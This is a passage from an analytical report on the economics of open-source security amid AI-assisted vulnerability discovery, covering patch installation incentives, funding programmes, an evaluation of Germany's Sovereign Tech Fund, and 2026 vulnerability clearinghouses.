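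After asking other maintainers whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with AI, Stanley (2026) advised colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they are necessary, and to be careful about using shared AI services to write fixes or advisories during one. Writing in April, Stanley also noted an objection to going further. Public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anybody could find the same flaw with one amounts to saying that anybody could find any flaw with enough time and money. Epoch's results weaken this objection once a fix is visible, but they provide little evidence about a flaw that nobody has hinted at.

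### Which rule applies to installation

For an isolated user, installing a fix is mostly a private good. Someone who edits photographs on a home computer gets the benefit of the update and has the trouble of installing it. A neighbour's update doesn't protect them, so they can't free ride on it. If they delay, they probably underestimate the danger or dislike restarting.

Installation becomes a weakest-link good when an attacker can use one machine to reach others. A company that has installed a fix on 99% of its 1,000 machines still has ten that an attacker can enter through. Raising the figure to 99.5% leaves five, which helps little if the attacker tries them all. That is why the 58% of flaws that organisations had only partly fixed in Verizon's data matter so much. Inside one company a manager can order the last ten updates, but nobody has that power when a supplier's neglected server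 gives attackers a route into its customers' systems. The supplier pays for the update, while the customers suffer much of the damage if it isn't installed.

Some harm to outsiders follows the total-effort rule instead. Attackers who hijack home routers to flood a website with traffic do more damage the more routers they control, so each owner who installs a fix reduces the damage slightly but gets almost none of the benefit. Break-ins at organisations fit the weakest-link rule better, because each network's security depends on the machines that get the fix last.

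### How one fix can help some users and harm others

The harm from publishing a flaw and the harm from staying silent, which Rescorla weighed, can fall on different people. Suppose a few attackers secretly know of a flaw, and every user has a 0.05% chance of a break-in each day, or 17% over a year. A defender then finds the flaw and the maintainers publish a fix. Once attackers have built an attack from the fix, anyone who hasn't installed it faces a 1% chance each day. For simplicity, the secret attacks stop when the fix comes out. The table shows each user's chance of a break-in over the year.

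| User installs the fix after | No fix, flaw stays secret | Attackers need 30 days | Attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| 30 days | 17% | 0% | 25% |
| 90 days | 17% | 45% | 59% |

In both cases, the fix helps users who install it quickly and harms the slowest. AI changes the outcome for users in between. When attackers need 30 days, everyone who installs the fix within 48 days is better off than if nobody had found the flaw. When attackers need one day, only those who install it within 19 days are better off.

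The table overstates the harm in one respect, because it assumes that the flaw would otherwise have stayed secret all year. With so many people running similar models on the same code, somebody else might well have published it, and the slow user would then have faced much the same danger. But the table also treats each fix separately, which understates the harm. If a company can install only so many updates a month, a search that produces hundreds of fixes makes it slower to install all of them.

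Users who update slowly often have little choice. Xiao and colleagues mention medical devices and industrial control systems, which may have fixed maintenance windows or software that only the manufacturer can change. KIberblick reports that Epoch's researchers worry most about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months. Owners of these phones may be willing to update but have no update to install.

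### Automatic updates, hardening and secrecy

Automatic updates remove the delay caused by users forgetting or procrastinating. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates took 27 days to reach half the machines, while manual updates took 41. In the invented example with fast attackers, installing on day 27 instead of day 41 lowers the risk from 33% to 23%, which is still higher than the 17% the user faced before anyone published a fix. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Epoch's fastest attack took half a day.

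Updating immediately is also risky, because an organisation may install a malicious version before anyone notices it. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations use outside libraries within a day of their release. Waiting a few days is sensible for a routine update, but it works only if somebody else installs or inspects the new version first, so it is a form of free riding. A company could delay routine updates and install only security fixes quickly, but it would have to confirm that each fix is genuine, since an attacker who controls a project can call any release a security fix.

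Hardening makes whole classes of flaw rarer or harder to exploit, so less depends on the speed of each update. Lbath and colleagues consider the evidence strong for memory-safe languages, which prevent common mistakes such as writing past the end of a buffer. As Android's developers adopted these languages, memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Hardening also helps against flaws that nobody has found yet. In Epoch's test, Firefox's other protections delayed the attack until the model found a way around them. But users still have to receive the hardened version once, and a router that gets no updates won't receive it. Replacing old code also takes years, while the attacks in these tests took hours or days.

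Keeping a security fix secret is more useful before its release than after. Ament and colleagues advise projects to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix. This advice suits Mozilla, which builds Firefox and sends it to most users itself. It is harder to follow for a component like Brotli, because the distributions and vendors that have copied the code need the fix early enough to prepare their own releases, and each recipient could leak it.

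Once the update is out, attackers can look for the flaw by comparing versions, even if nobody has described it. Anthropic's Windows test shows that they may not need the source code. Withholding the explanation for a few weeks would still slow down less capable attackers. But the update should be labelled as a security fix, because far fewer users install silent fixes, according to CISA's guide.

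## Who pays for open-source security

A search that finds hundreds of flaws leaves other people with months of work, which someone has to fund or do unpaid. If the result of that work depends on total effort or the best shot, Varian's model predicts that one large user pays and the rest free ride.

### What open-source software is worth to its users

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou published the best-known estimates in a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper. They estimated what it would cost to rewrite the most widely used open-source packages once (replacement cost) and what it would cost if every company that uses a package had to write its own copy (use value). heise online's *Harvard study* reports a replacement cost of $4.15 billion and a use value of $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much.

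According to The Stack, a technology news site, the researchers started with a census of components in companies' software and scans of nearly nine million websites. They counted the lines of code in each package and converted them into hours of work using a standard model called COCOMO II. If a package would cost $100,000 to write and 2,000 companies use it, it adds $100,000 to the replacement cost and $200 million to the use value. Both totals are too low because the data left out operating systems.

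In *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* (2024), Whitacre objects that a company that lost a free package would usually buy a substitute instead of writing one. Hoffmann and colleagues consider this case in an appendix. They assume that a single firm rewrites and sells each package, and they arrive at a figure of only $177 million. Whitacre concludes that companies would spend almost nothing extra if open source didn't exist. This conclusion goes too far, because the $177 million is less than a twentieth of what the packages would cost to write, and a product is usually worth more to its buyers than they pay for it.

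The $8.8 trillion is best read as an upper limit on what companies would pay for the packages it covers, since no company would pay more for a package than its cheapest alternative costs. It also measures the benefit of having the software at all. A company deciding whether to pay for a repair compares the cost with the losses the repair would prevent, and neither estimate includes those losses.

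According to heise online's report on the study, about 3,000 developers account for around 95% of the use value of open-source software. Employing all of them at an assumed $200,000 a year would cost $600 million a year. The people who wrote the code don't always maintain it now, so the cost of paying current maintainers could differ, but the sum is small for an industry this size.

### Payment in employees' time

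Companies can reply that they already pay, because their employees write and maintain open-source code during working hours. *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024), a survey by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and university researchers, provides the best evidence for this. Of 501 responses, 159 had enough information to value the organisation's contribution. Together these organisations gave $1.7 billion a year, 86% of it in employees' time. Extrapolating to about 21,000 contributing organisations worldwide gave an estimate of $7.7 billion a year, ranging from $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion depending on assumed wages and the number of contributors.

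The total is sensitive to the estimation method and to the largest contributors. To value labour, the researchers multiplied the number of employees who contribute by the share of their time and a wage of $45 an hour. The median organisation supplied the equivalent of four full-time developers, while the largest supplied the equivalent of 7,200, or 43% of all the labour in the sample. When the researchers used only the hours that respondents reported directly, the total for 47 organisations was just $9 million. They reduced the weight of large contributors before extrapolating, because scaling up the survey without this adjustment would have given $225 billion, roughly what all software developers in the United States earn.

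Even if $7.7 billion is about right, much of it may have little to do with security. Organisations were most likely to contribute code to projects they manage themselves (38%), followed by projects they depend on (34%). Bug reports and new features each made up 19% of the kinds of code contribution they named, and security audits made up 6%. These look like shares of answers, not of money, so 6% of $7.7 billion would not be an estimate of security spending. Most companies could not supply that figure either, since only 20% of the organisations that described their contributions could say how many hours their employees spent on open source.

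*Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) breaks down $162 million of its respondents' cash payments. Of this, 57% went to contractors, 37% to foundations and projects, 4% to individual maintainers and 1% to bounties. Maintainers received about $6.5 million directly, although some contractors and foundation employees are also maintainers.

The objection is partly right. Companies do contribute a lot, and work that an employer pays for out of self-interest protects other users just as well as a donation would. But this is consistent with Varian's model, which predicts only that companies will stop contributing too early. Comparing $7.7 billion with $8.8 trillion can't show whether they have, because that depends on what another million dollars would achieve.

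### Unpaid maintainers and small teams

In a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, 60% said they were not paid for their work, which was no improvement on the previous survey (*60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*). The survey was run by Tidelift, whose business was getting companies to pay maintainers. In an earlier Tidelift survey, 20% of the maintainers who called themselves unpaid had some income from their projects.

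Companies could still be paying for most of the work even if most maintainers are volunteers. Suppose 60 of 100 maintainers are unpaid and work five hours a week each, while the other 40 each work 35 hours a week for an employer. Paid staff then do 82% of the work, measured in hours. Security also depends on which components the volunteers maintain, and neither survey shows that.

Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22% of surveyed maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. Their main reasons were competing priorities (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%). Fewer cited low pay (38%), though that was up from 32% in the previous survey. Higher pay could also help with competing priorities if it let maintainers give up other work.

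Many important projects depend on very few people. Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits* (2026) reports from Census III, a later census of the kind Hoffmann and colleagues used, that in 64% of the most-used projects, four or fewer developers write 80% of the changes. Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026) describes a Reddit user's count of who wrote each change to 23 basic programs, including XZ Utils and sudo. Eleven of the programs relied on one or two people. The headline of *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, by Ferreira (2026), gives "nearly half" for critical open-source software in general. This may be the same count, since 11 of 23 is 48%, but 23 projects chosen by one person can't support so broad a claim.

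### Do the right users pay?

The lopsided survey results fit the total-effort and best-shot models fairly well. One organisation supplies 43% of the labour, the median organisation supplies four developers, and most users never pay, according to computing experts whose views Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*.

About 21,000 organisations contribute, although the model predicts a single payer. One reason is that the model applies to each component separately, and different companies care most about different components. Another is that contributors get things that free riders don't, such as the features they want or an advantage in hiring. In the survey by Boysel and colleagues, 83% of organisations said their open-source work was at least somewhat important to prospective employees.

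The largest contributor does not necessarily have the highest benefit-cost ratio. Smaller firms tended to call their support for open source extremely critical to their operations, while larger ones called it somewhat important. Testing the prediction properly would require data on what each company gains from and contributes to each component, and no survey collects that much detail.

Foundations' incomes give some support to the weakest-link prediction that small but essential components are underfunded. Zorz puts 2024 income at $292 million for the Linux Foundation and $2.4 million for the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. The Linux Foundation spends its money on much besides security, so the gap in security spending could be smaller than the gap in income.

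A finished program that rarely changes may need only one careful person, so a small team is not always a neglected one. Large projects can also be under the most pressure. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, by Zorz (2026), covers a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. In projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers judged that close to a third of the code changes they received were poor or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. Their main worry about AI-assisted work was burnout, while those in smaller projects ranked code quality first. These answers concern code contributions, not vulnerability reports, but the same people usually review both.

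Some underfunding occurs because companies don't know which open-source components they use, rather than because they free ride. Vlad Miricioiu worked on the Open Source Pledge, which asks companies to pay maintainers $2,000 a year for each developer on the company's staff. In RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), he explains that companies kept asking whom to pay. Scans of their software gave incomplete answers, because a program can contain a compiled copy of another program that isn't on any list. Boysel and colleagues found that the most common obstacles were a lack of staff time (26%) and money (20%), but their respondents could only answer for the dependencies they knew about.

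### Grants after each disaster

Large grants for open-source security have tended to follow serious failures. In April 2014, weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, the Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. The first recipients included OpenSSL, which got two full-time developers, and OpenSSH. OpenSSL's security work improved, but Heartbleed had also brought it new volunteers and attention, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the money.

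The Linux Foundation merged the initiative into OpenSSF in 2020. Google and Microsoft put $5 million into a related programme, Alpha-Omega, in 2022. Its "Alpha" side helps a few critical projects directly, and its "Omega" side was intended to scan thousands of others automatically.

Log4Shell prompted governments to act. Germany's economics ministry launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, which became the Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) describes contracts that start at €50,000, have no upper limit and last 6 to 24 months. With 187 projects in its portfolio, the fund must have committed at least €9.35 million, and probably far more. The agency also runs a fellowship that pays individual developers and a "resilience" programme for finding and fixing critical flaws.

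AI companies have offered both money and free use of their models. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers cope with the large number of automated security findings. A few weeks later Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models through Glasswing.

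| Programme | Sum | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative, 2014 | $3.9 million pledged over three years | Developers' time and audits |
| Alpha-Omega, 2022 | $5 million at the start | Security staff, audits and scanning |
| Sovereign Tech Fund, 2022 | €50,000 or more per contract | Maintenance and new development |
| Open Source Pledge, from about 2024 | $7.2 million by October 2026 | Whatever the maintainers choose |
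| Linux Foundation grants, 2026 | $12.5 million | Triage and repair |
| Glasswing usage credits, 2026 | Up to $100 million | Mostly discovery |

This pattern resembles Böhme and Moore's model, in which a defender waits for an attack and then repairs the link that was hit. The pattern may not continue. After a wave of AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, the head of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, told Politico "We're running on fumes", according to Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026). Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, feared that people "will just not care enough" to act.

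### Money for searching and money for repair

At list price, the usage credits are worth eight times the grants, though they cost Anthropic less than that. Most of the credits let partners search their own software. A maintainer with access to the model can also use credits to draft patches, but credits don't pay anyone to review and release the patches. OpenAI's kernel search alone used $1.2 million of computing, almost a tenth of what the seven donors gave in total. Bounties also mostly reward discovery, and Google spent more than $17 million on them in 2025, according to Pesoli and colleagues.

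Paying for more searching achieves little when repair is the limit, but funders could afford to pay for repair. At $150 an hour and four hours per report, $12.5 million would pay for assessing about 20,800 reports, four times as many as Anthropic had sent to maintainers by November 2026. The difficulty is finding people who know the code well enough and whom the project trusts. In the Linux Foundation's announcement of the grants, the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman similarly warned that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem. He expected more from OpenSSF's staff, who can help with triage.

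Funders may also prefer to pay for something new. One respondent to the survey by Boysel and colleagues complained that basic maintenance is always a struggle to fund, because funders like to pay for features but not for closing issues.

### An evaluation of Germany's fund

Most funding programmes report what they paid for, which doesn't show what would have happened without the money. Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the Sovereign Tech Agency, tried to estimate this for four of the oldest projects in the agency's fund: curl, the Python Package Index, RubyGems and the programming language Fortran. Together they had 12 funded code repositories.

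For comparison, Domenech Burin chose 62 unfunded repositories with similar rankings and similar numbers of dependent projects, user stars and copies, then applied a method called generalised synthetic control. This method identifies trends that the unfunded repositories share, measures how closely each funded repository followed them before its contract, and projects what its activity would have been without the funding. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and projected activity. The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least that large if funding had no effect.

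| Activity | Estimated effect of funding | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code (commits) | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed changes | +138% | 0.04 |
| Accepted changes | +175% | 0.04 |
| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.06 |

Domenech Burin concludes that the fund gets existing developers to do more, but finds no evidence that it attracts new ones, clears the backlog or speeds up releases. The contracts pay for development work, so the extra code changes mainly show that the fund got the work it paid for. That result is still useful, because the fund could have paid for work the developers would have done anyway.

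Domenech Burin estimates that releases fell by almost half, but treats this as no effect because the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. It deserves more attention because users get fixes through releases, so a real fall could leave them waiting longer for fixes already in the code. The fall could also be harmless, if developers put more changes into each release, or it could be noise, since the projection fitted releases poorly even before the funding.

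If a project used to open and close 100 issues a quarter, the estimates imply that it now opens 349 and closes 227, so it resolves many more issues but its backlog grows. The estimate for closed issues is too uncertain to rely on. It is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the number of closed issues stayed the same.

Other weaknesses affect all the results. The 12 repositories belong to only four projects, and five of the repositories belong to the Python Package Index. With seven outcomes, a p-value of 0.04 could easily arise by chance, and only the increases in commits and new issues remain significant after the simplest correction, which divides the 5% threshold by seven. The paper mentions 54 quarters of data before funding, but fewer than 50 have passed since 2015, when its data begin. Domenech Burin advises reading the estimates as showing the direction of the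 effects, not their precise size.

None of the seven outcomes measures security. A project can double its commits by adding features, and some of those will contain new flaws. Curl's contract covered 122 known bugs, so the number the developers fixed would be a better test than the number of commits. The evaluation also provides little evidence about the agency's other programmes, which are meant to directly support people and fix critical flaws.

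### Whether grants replace other effort

A grant can add less effort than it funds if others cut their effort in response. In the earlier example of total effort, company 1 supplies all 2.48 units. If a public fund adds one unit, company 1 cuts its effort to 1.48 and security stays the same. If the fund instead pays 40% of company 1's costs, the company's benefit-cost ratio rises from 12 to 20, and the company supplies ln 20, or 3.00 units, which is the social optimum.

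The same holds under weakest link, where company 2 limits the level. If a fund gives company 2 a little free effort, company 2 does that much less itself. If the fund instead pays a fifth of company 2's costs, company 2's ratio rises from 8 to 10, so it supplies ln 10. Company 1 matches it, and both reach the optimum. In the model, then, a fund should share the cost of each additional hour rather than donate hours. But a component that no company supports has no company money to displace, so a grant can work there. Displacement is a greater danger at famous projects with rich users.

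Domenech Burin didn't track company payments, so the evaluation can't show whether German grants replaced private money. The rise in commits makes it unlikely that the grants completely displaced other labour in the funded repositories. But a company could still have moved its own developers or donations to another project, which might have needed them too.

Pay could also put off volunteers, who may lose enthusiasm once the work feels like a job, or resent a colleague getting paid when they don't. The worry is reasonable, since the Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* reports that maintainers rank making an impact, learning and creative work above getting paid, but the evidence so far doesn't support it. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) studied GitHub Sponsors, through which users send developers money, and found a slight short-term rise in development activity after sponsorship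 began and no significant change in discussion. Of the maintainers, 50.4% said that sponsorship motivated them fully or a great deal, and 22.5% said it didn't motivate them at all. Only 20.7% were satisfied with the amount.

Such small payments are a weak test of what a salary would do. The German contracts are larger, and the number of contributors to the funded repositories hardly changed. That could mean that no volunteers left, or that newly paid developers replaced some who did.

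The best comparison group would be projects that the Sovereign Tech Agency shortlisted but couldn't afford to fund. Domenech Burin wanted to use them, but they had not agreed to let their data be used for research. If future applicants agreed to this in advance and listed the paid and volunteer hours they already received, the agency could follow the funded and unfunded projects and see whether its money added to those hours or replaced them.

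## Clearinghouses and shared repair teams

Even with enough money, someone has to decide who works on which flaw. In the summer of 2026, technology companies, banks and the US government set up several bodies to do this. Some are clearinghouses, which collect reports from many finders and pass them to the right maintainers. Others supply engineers who write repairs, and a few do both.

### From many reports to one

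OpenSSL's maintainers say they used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month, but were getting about 70 by August 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). At four hours each, as assumed earlier for curl, handling them would take almost two people working full time.

A clearinghouse receives such reports first, usually through a private website. Its staff then look for duplicates. Two finders may describe the same flaw differently, and 1,000 reports make 499,500 pairs to compare. Software therefore has to narrow the search, for example by grouping reports about the same function. An engineer verifies each remaining report by reproducing the flaw in the current version. The staff rank the confirmed flaws by danger and send each one to the project's maintainers, ideally with a tested fix. Finally, they track whether the maintainers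 release the fix and whether users install it.

Suppose finders send 1,000 reports, of which 30% are duplicates and half of the rest are wrong. Maintainers who spend four hours on every report need 4,000 hours. A clearinghouse that removes the duplicates and spends four hours checking each of the other 700 needs 2,800 hours and passes on 350 reports. If the maintainers then spend an hour on each of those, total work falls by only about a fifth, but the maintainers' share falls from 4,000 hours to 350. The clearinghouse can hire people to do the checking, which a volunteer project usually can't.

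Ranking vulnerabilities is harder to centralise. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that no central body can produce one ranking of patches that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. This is a good argument about installing patches. But each software project has a single queue of repairs to write, and a government that knows what foreign spies and criminals are looking for could help maintainers decide what to fix first.

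Moussouris also wants every new scheme to measure repair rates, time to patch and recurring bugs before and after it starts, because otherwise nobody will know whether it helped.

### The schemes of 2026

| Scheme | Organisers | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwell, May | IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat | Repair the package versions that Red Hat's business customers use |
| Athena, June | Chainguard and about two dozen companies | Combine AI findings, write patches and build repaired versions |
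| Akrites, June | Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members | Run a shared response team for critical open-source projects |
| OSERA, June | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for finance | Strengthen the open-source software that financial firms use |
| Gold Eagle, July | US Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | Collect, check and rank reports for government and industry |

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites with founders including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Each member must supply one to ten engineers and pay a fee, according to Poireault (2026) in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. Alpha-Omega provides seed money. Christopher Robinson, Akrites' technical head, said in August that he had already received thousands of reports and estimated that 30% were duplicates. Akrites was still testing its platform and planned to start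 taking automated reports in September, so these figures show the demand for its work but not its results.

Athena, a coalition led by the software security company Chainguard, has more impressive figures. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reports that it had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects by late June. Chainguard had unveiled the coalition only about two weeks before, so much of the work must have started earlier. The total also doesn't show how many of the patches maintainers accepted and released.

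Lightwell has by far the most money. Its $5 billion is 400 times the combined grants the Linux Foundation announced in March, although IBM and Red Hat are investing in a business, not making a donation. Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, told Poireault that banks had used advanced AI models to find flaws they were not equipped to fix. The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) addresses this problem.

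In June, President Trump ordered the creation of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities. A White House official told The Record, in *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, that government and industry engineers would triage and fix flaws together. Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform that CERT/CC developed in 2020 for private discussion between finders and vendors. The White House said Gold Eagle would use existing resources, but Moussouris warns in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that CERT/CC lacks the analysts for a programme of this size. The article adds that reports could wait weeks or months for review.

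None of these bodies can make a maintainer accept a fix or a company install one. That includes the government-backed Gold Eagle, which coordinates repairs but does not order them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

### Avoiding duplicate searches

Gold Eagle is supposed to coordinate who scans what, to prevent some of the repeated searches that are wasted if vulnerability discovery is a best-shot good. Moussouris replies that this "only works on the people inside the tent", because other researchers will keep scanning whatever they like. She thinks it is more realistic to stop government agencies from repeating one another's scans.

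Even among a clearinghouse's participants, one search per project could be too few. A clearinghouse that had assigned the Linux kernel to a single searcher would have saved computing, but it might have missed many of the flaws that OpenAI found there after others had searched. A clearinghouse that lets several people search and removes duplicates from their reports keeps the extra discoveries and still saves maintainers' time. This is usually the better approach, because searching has become easier while maintainers' time is still scarce.

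Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks the worry about false reports is "probably a bit outdated" because companies have become better at filtering them. But a report that passes the finder's filter may still describe something the project doesn't regard as a vulnerability, as Anthropic's reports to curl showed.

### Projects with no maintainer

On the weakest-link view, help should go to the projects that get the least care. Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer, and it would fix the latest version itself.

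Some open-source developers saw this role as a threat. *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Perez, 2026) quotes Eli Schwartz of the Gentoo Linux project, who had heard that Akrites would take over a project that didn't fix flaws "fast enough". Schwartz objected that the Linux Foundation's backers were offering to copy projects and maintain the copies after failing for 20 years to pay the people who wrote the originals. In the same discussion, David Wheeler, who works for the foundation but not on Akrites, quoted the announcement to show that the role applies only where there is no active maintainer, and that in other cases fixes go to the project "on maintainers' terms" (Wheeler, 2026).

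This answers the accusation as Schwartz made it, but the announcement doesn't define "active". A volunteer who answers emails once a month might seem active to their users but not to a bank that needs an urgent flaw fixed. Lorenc's launch statement mentions overwhelmed or unreachable maintainers in the same sentence as those who haven't touched a project in years. Akrites could reduce the conflict by publishing a fixed waiting period and returning control to any maintainer who reappears.

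Adopting a project doesn't automatically protect its users. If Akrites can't publish under the old name, it has to release the fix under a new one, and every downstream developer has to switch. If it gets control of the old name, users get the fix easily but have to trust new people with a program they already run. The XZ Utils attacker gained access in much the same way, so Akrites needs to show users who is making the changes.

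### Companies that stay outside

Pooling engineers is a response to free riding under total effort. By November 2026, maintainers had received 4,458 reports from Anthropic that had no known patch. Suppose each needs six hours of checking and repair, then two hours of a maintainer's time, as in the careful search described earlier. The checking and repair would take about 26,700 hours, or a year's work for 17 engineers at 1,600 hours each. Akrites' founders must each supply at least one engineer, so even the minimum contribution would cover this work if all the engineers worked full time. Maintainers would need to spend 8,900 hours, an average of 13 for each of the 680 projects that received reports.

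That is surprisingly manageable, but Anthropic is only one source of reports, and an engineer new to a project may need much longer than six hours. Some of the engineers may also have worked on the same projects before, in which case Akrites changes who employs them but adds little effort to those projects.

A larger difficulty is that a company can free ride on the coalition itself. In the earlier example, 100 identical companies each value a working component at 8 and pay 1 per unit of effort. Acting separately, they leave a 1 in 8 chance of failure. If 20 of them form a coalition and maximise their joint benefit, they supply ln 160, or 5.08 units, and the chance of failure falls to 1 in 160. Each member pays 0.25, and the other 80 pay nothing.

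A member that leaves saves the 0.25. The remaining 19 still reduce the chance of failure to 1 in 152, so the company that leaves loses only 0.003 in security. Every member has the same incentive to leave, and with these figures even a coalition of two would not last. To keep its members, the coalition of 20 has to give each of them something worth about 0.25 that outsiders don't get.

Reputation may be enough to motivate some companies, and others may want influence over which projects come first. Akrites also has three levels of membership with different benefits. Its founders accept that outsiders will benefit without paying, since Robinson describes its sole mission as making fixes available to everyone. In their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, they admit that companies collectively need to contribute more.

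### Fixes for members first

A club good is non-rival, like a public good, but its owner can exclude people who don't pay, as in Rosenzweig's example of a cinema. A fix that Akrites sends upstream is close to a public good, because anybody can take it. Lightwell's fixes are closer to a club good. Moussouris writes that Akrites coordinates disclosure while Lightwell "sells the fix".

Selling fixes can increase the supply of them. Lightwell concentrates on the package versions that Red Hat's customers run, which maintainers often no longer support, as with the old Node.js releases that still contain the Brotli flaw. If nobody would have repaired an old version for free, a customer who pays for the repair takes nothing away from other users. The danger is that a company assigns good engineers to private copies when the same hours upstream would have protected everyone. Red Hat says its part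 in Akrites is to help patch flaws at the source, so it has committed to both upstream repairs and paid fixes.

Athena lies in between. It sends maintainers batches of reports with the duplicates removed, but it also rebuilds affected projects as hardened versions before public disclosure. If only members or paying customers get those versions, everyone else has to wait for protection. A hardened version that leaks also gives attackers a clue to the flaw. In the earlier example of fast attackers, a user who installed a fix 30 days late had a 25% chance of a break-in. Outsiders would face the same risk if members got a hardened version 30 days early and it leaked at once, but they would have no fix to install during that time.

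Early access is an old practice in open source. Linux distributions have a private mailing list, the distros list, where projects send them finished fixes before publication. The distributions use the time to prepare updates for all their users, including those who pay nothing. Giving them early access is easier to justify than giving it to a bank that protects only itself, though an early warning for a hospital or power company could prevent harm to many other people. Akrites promises to help operators of critical infrastructure install fixes before attackers strike, and JPMorganChase's security chief wants it to measure success by patches deployed, not patches published. Neither aim requires the operators to learn about a flaw months before everyone else.

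### A store of unfixed flaws

Moussouris asks why anyone would "hack [more than a thousand] open-source projects" when a single break-in at a clearinghouse could yield all their flaws. The number of unfixed flaws in a clearinghouse equals the number that arrive each month times the number of months each one stays. If 500 arrive every month and maintainers take four months to fix them, the clearinghouse holds 2,000. Halving the repair time would halve that number. A clearinghouse with too few analysts works more slowly, so it holds more unfixed flaws and is a better target for attackers.

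Akrites' founders argue that coordination makes leaks less likely, because every additional party that knows of an unpatched flaw raises the risk. But the companies that found a flaw still know about it after they report it, so the clearinghouse adds another party. To make up for this, it has to shorten the wait for a patch.

| Who knows of the flaw | Months until the fix | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
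| Five finders and maintainers | 4 | 18% |
| The same five and a clearinghouse | 2 | 11% |
| The same six and 20 coalition members | 2 | 41% |

The coalition is safer than separate reporting only if most of its members can't see most of the reports. Akrites describes an undisclosed flaw in a popular package as a weapon and puts preventing leaks first. Before opening its platform, it planned a security audit and a trial break-in by its members' experts. Gold Eagle started in a weaker position because it was already receiving reports of flaws in July, while its administrators were still building a system to distribute them without leaks.

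Past security failures in the US government make this worrying. Moussouris mentions that keys to CISA's cloud computing accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the bureau shut down systems in November and did not disclose what the attackers might have seen. The hack shows that attackers can get into the Treasury, which leads the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, but it isn't evidence of a leak from the clearinghouse itself, because the bureau doesn't run Gold Eagle and reports arrive through Carnegie Mellon's platform.

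Finders may also fear that a government will exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it. According to Inside Privacy, the order behind Gold Eagle directs the Treasury to consult the National Security Agency. That agency breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. The administration says the purpose is repair, and CERT/CC coordinates disclosure of the reports it receives. A finder can limit the danger by reporting the flaw to the maintainers and the government at the same time and setting a deadline. The government then can't prevent the repair, although it could still exploit the flaw until users install the fix.

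Companies also have a legal reason not to report flaws. A lawyer warns in Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, that reporting them to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Flaws that have no fix yet are the most important ones to report to a clearinghouse, but Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research, in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, that companies may hesitate most over these.

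### Several clearinghouses at once

Poireault counts five private initiatives announced within about two months, including one by Nvidia, the AI chipmaker. Gold Eagle brings the total to six, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, reports that California has announced its own programme. If two people find the same flaw and each picks one of five clearinghouses at random, they will pick different ones four times out of five, and the maintainer will still get two reports unless the clearinghouses check their reports against each other.

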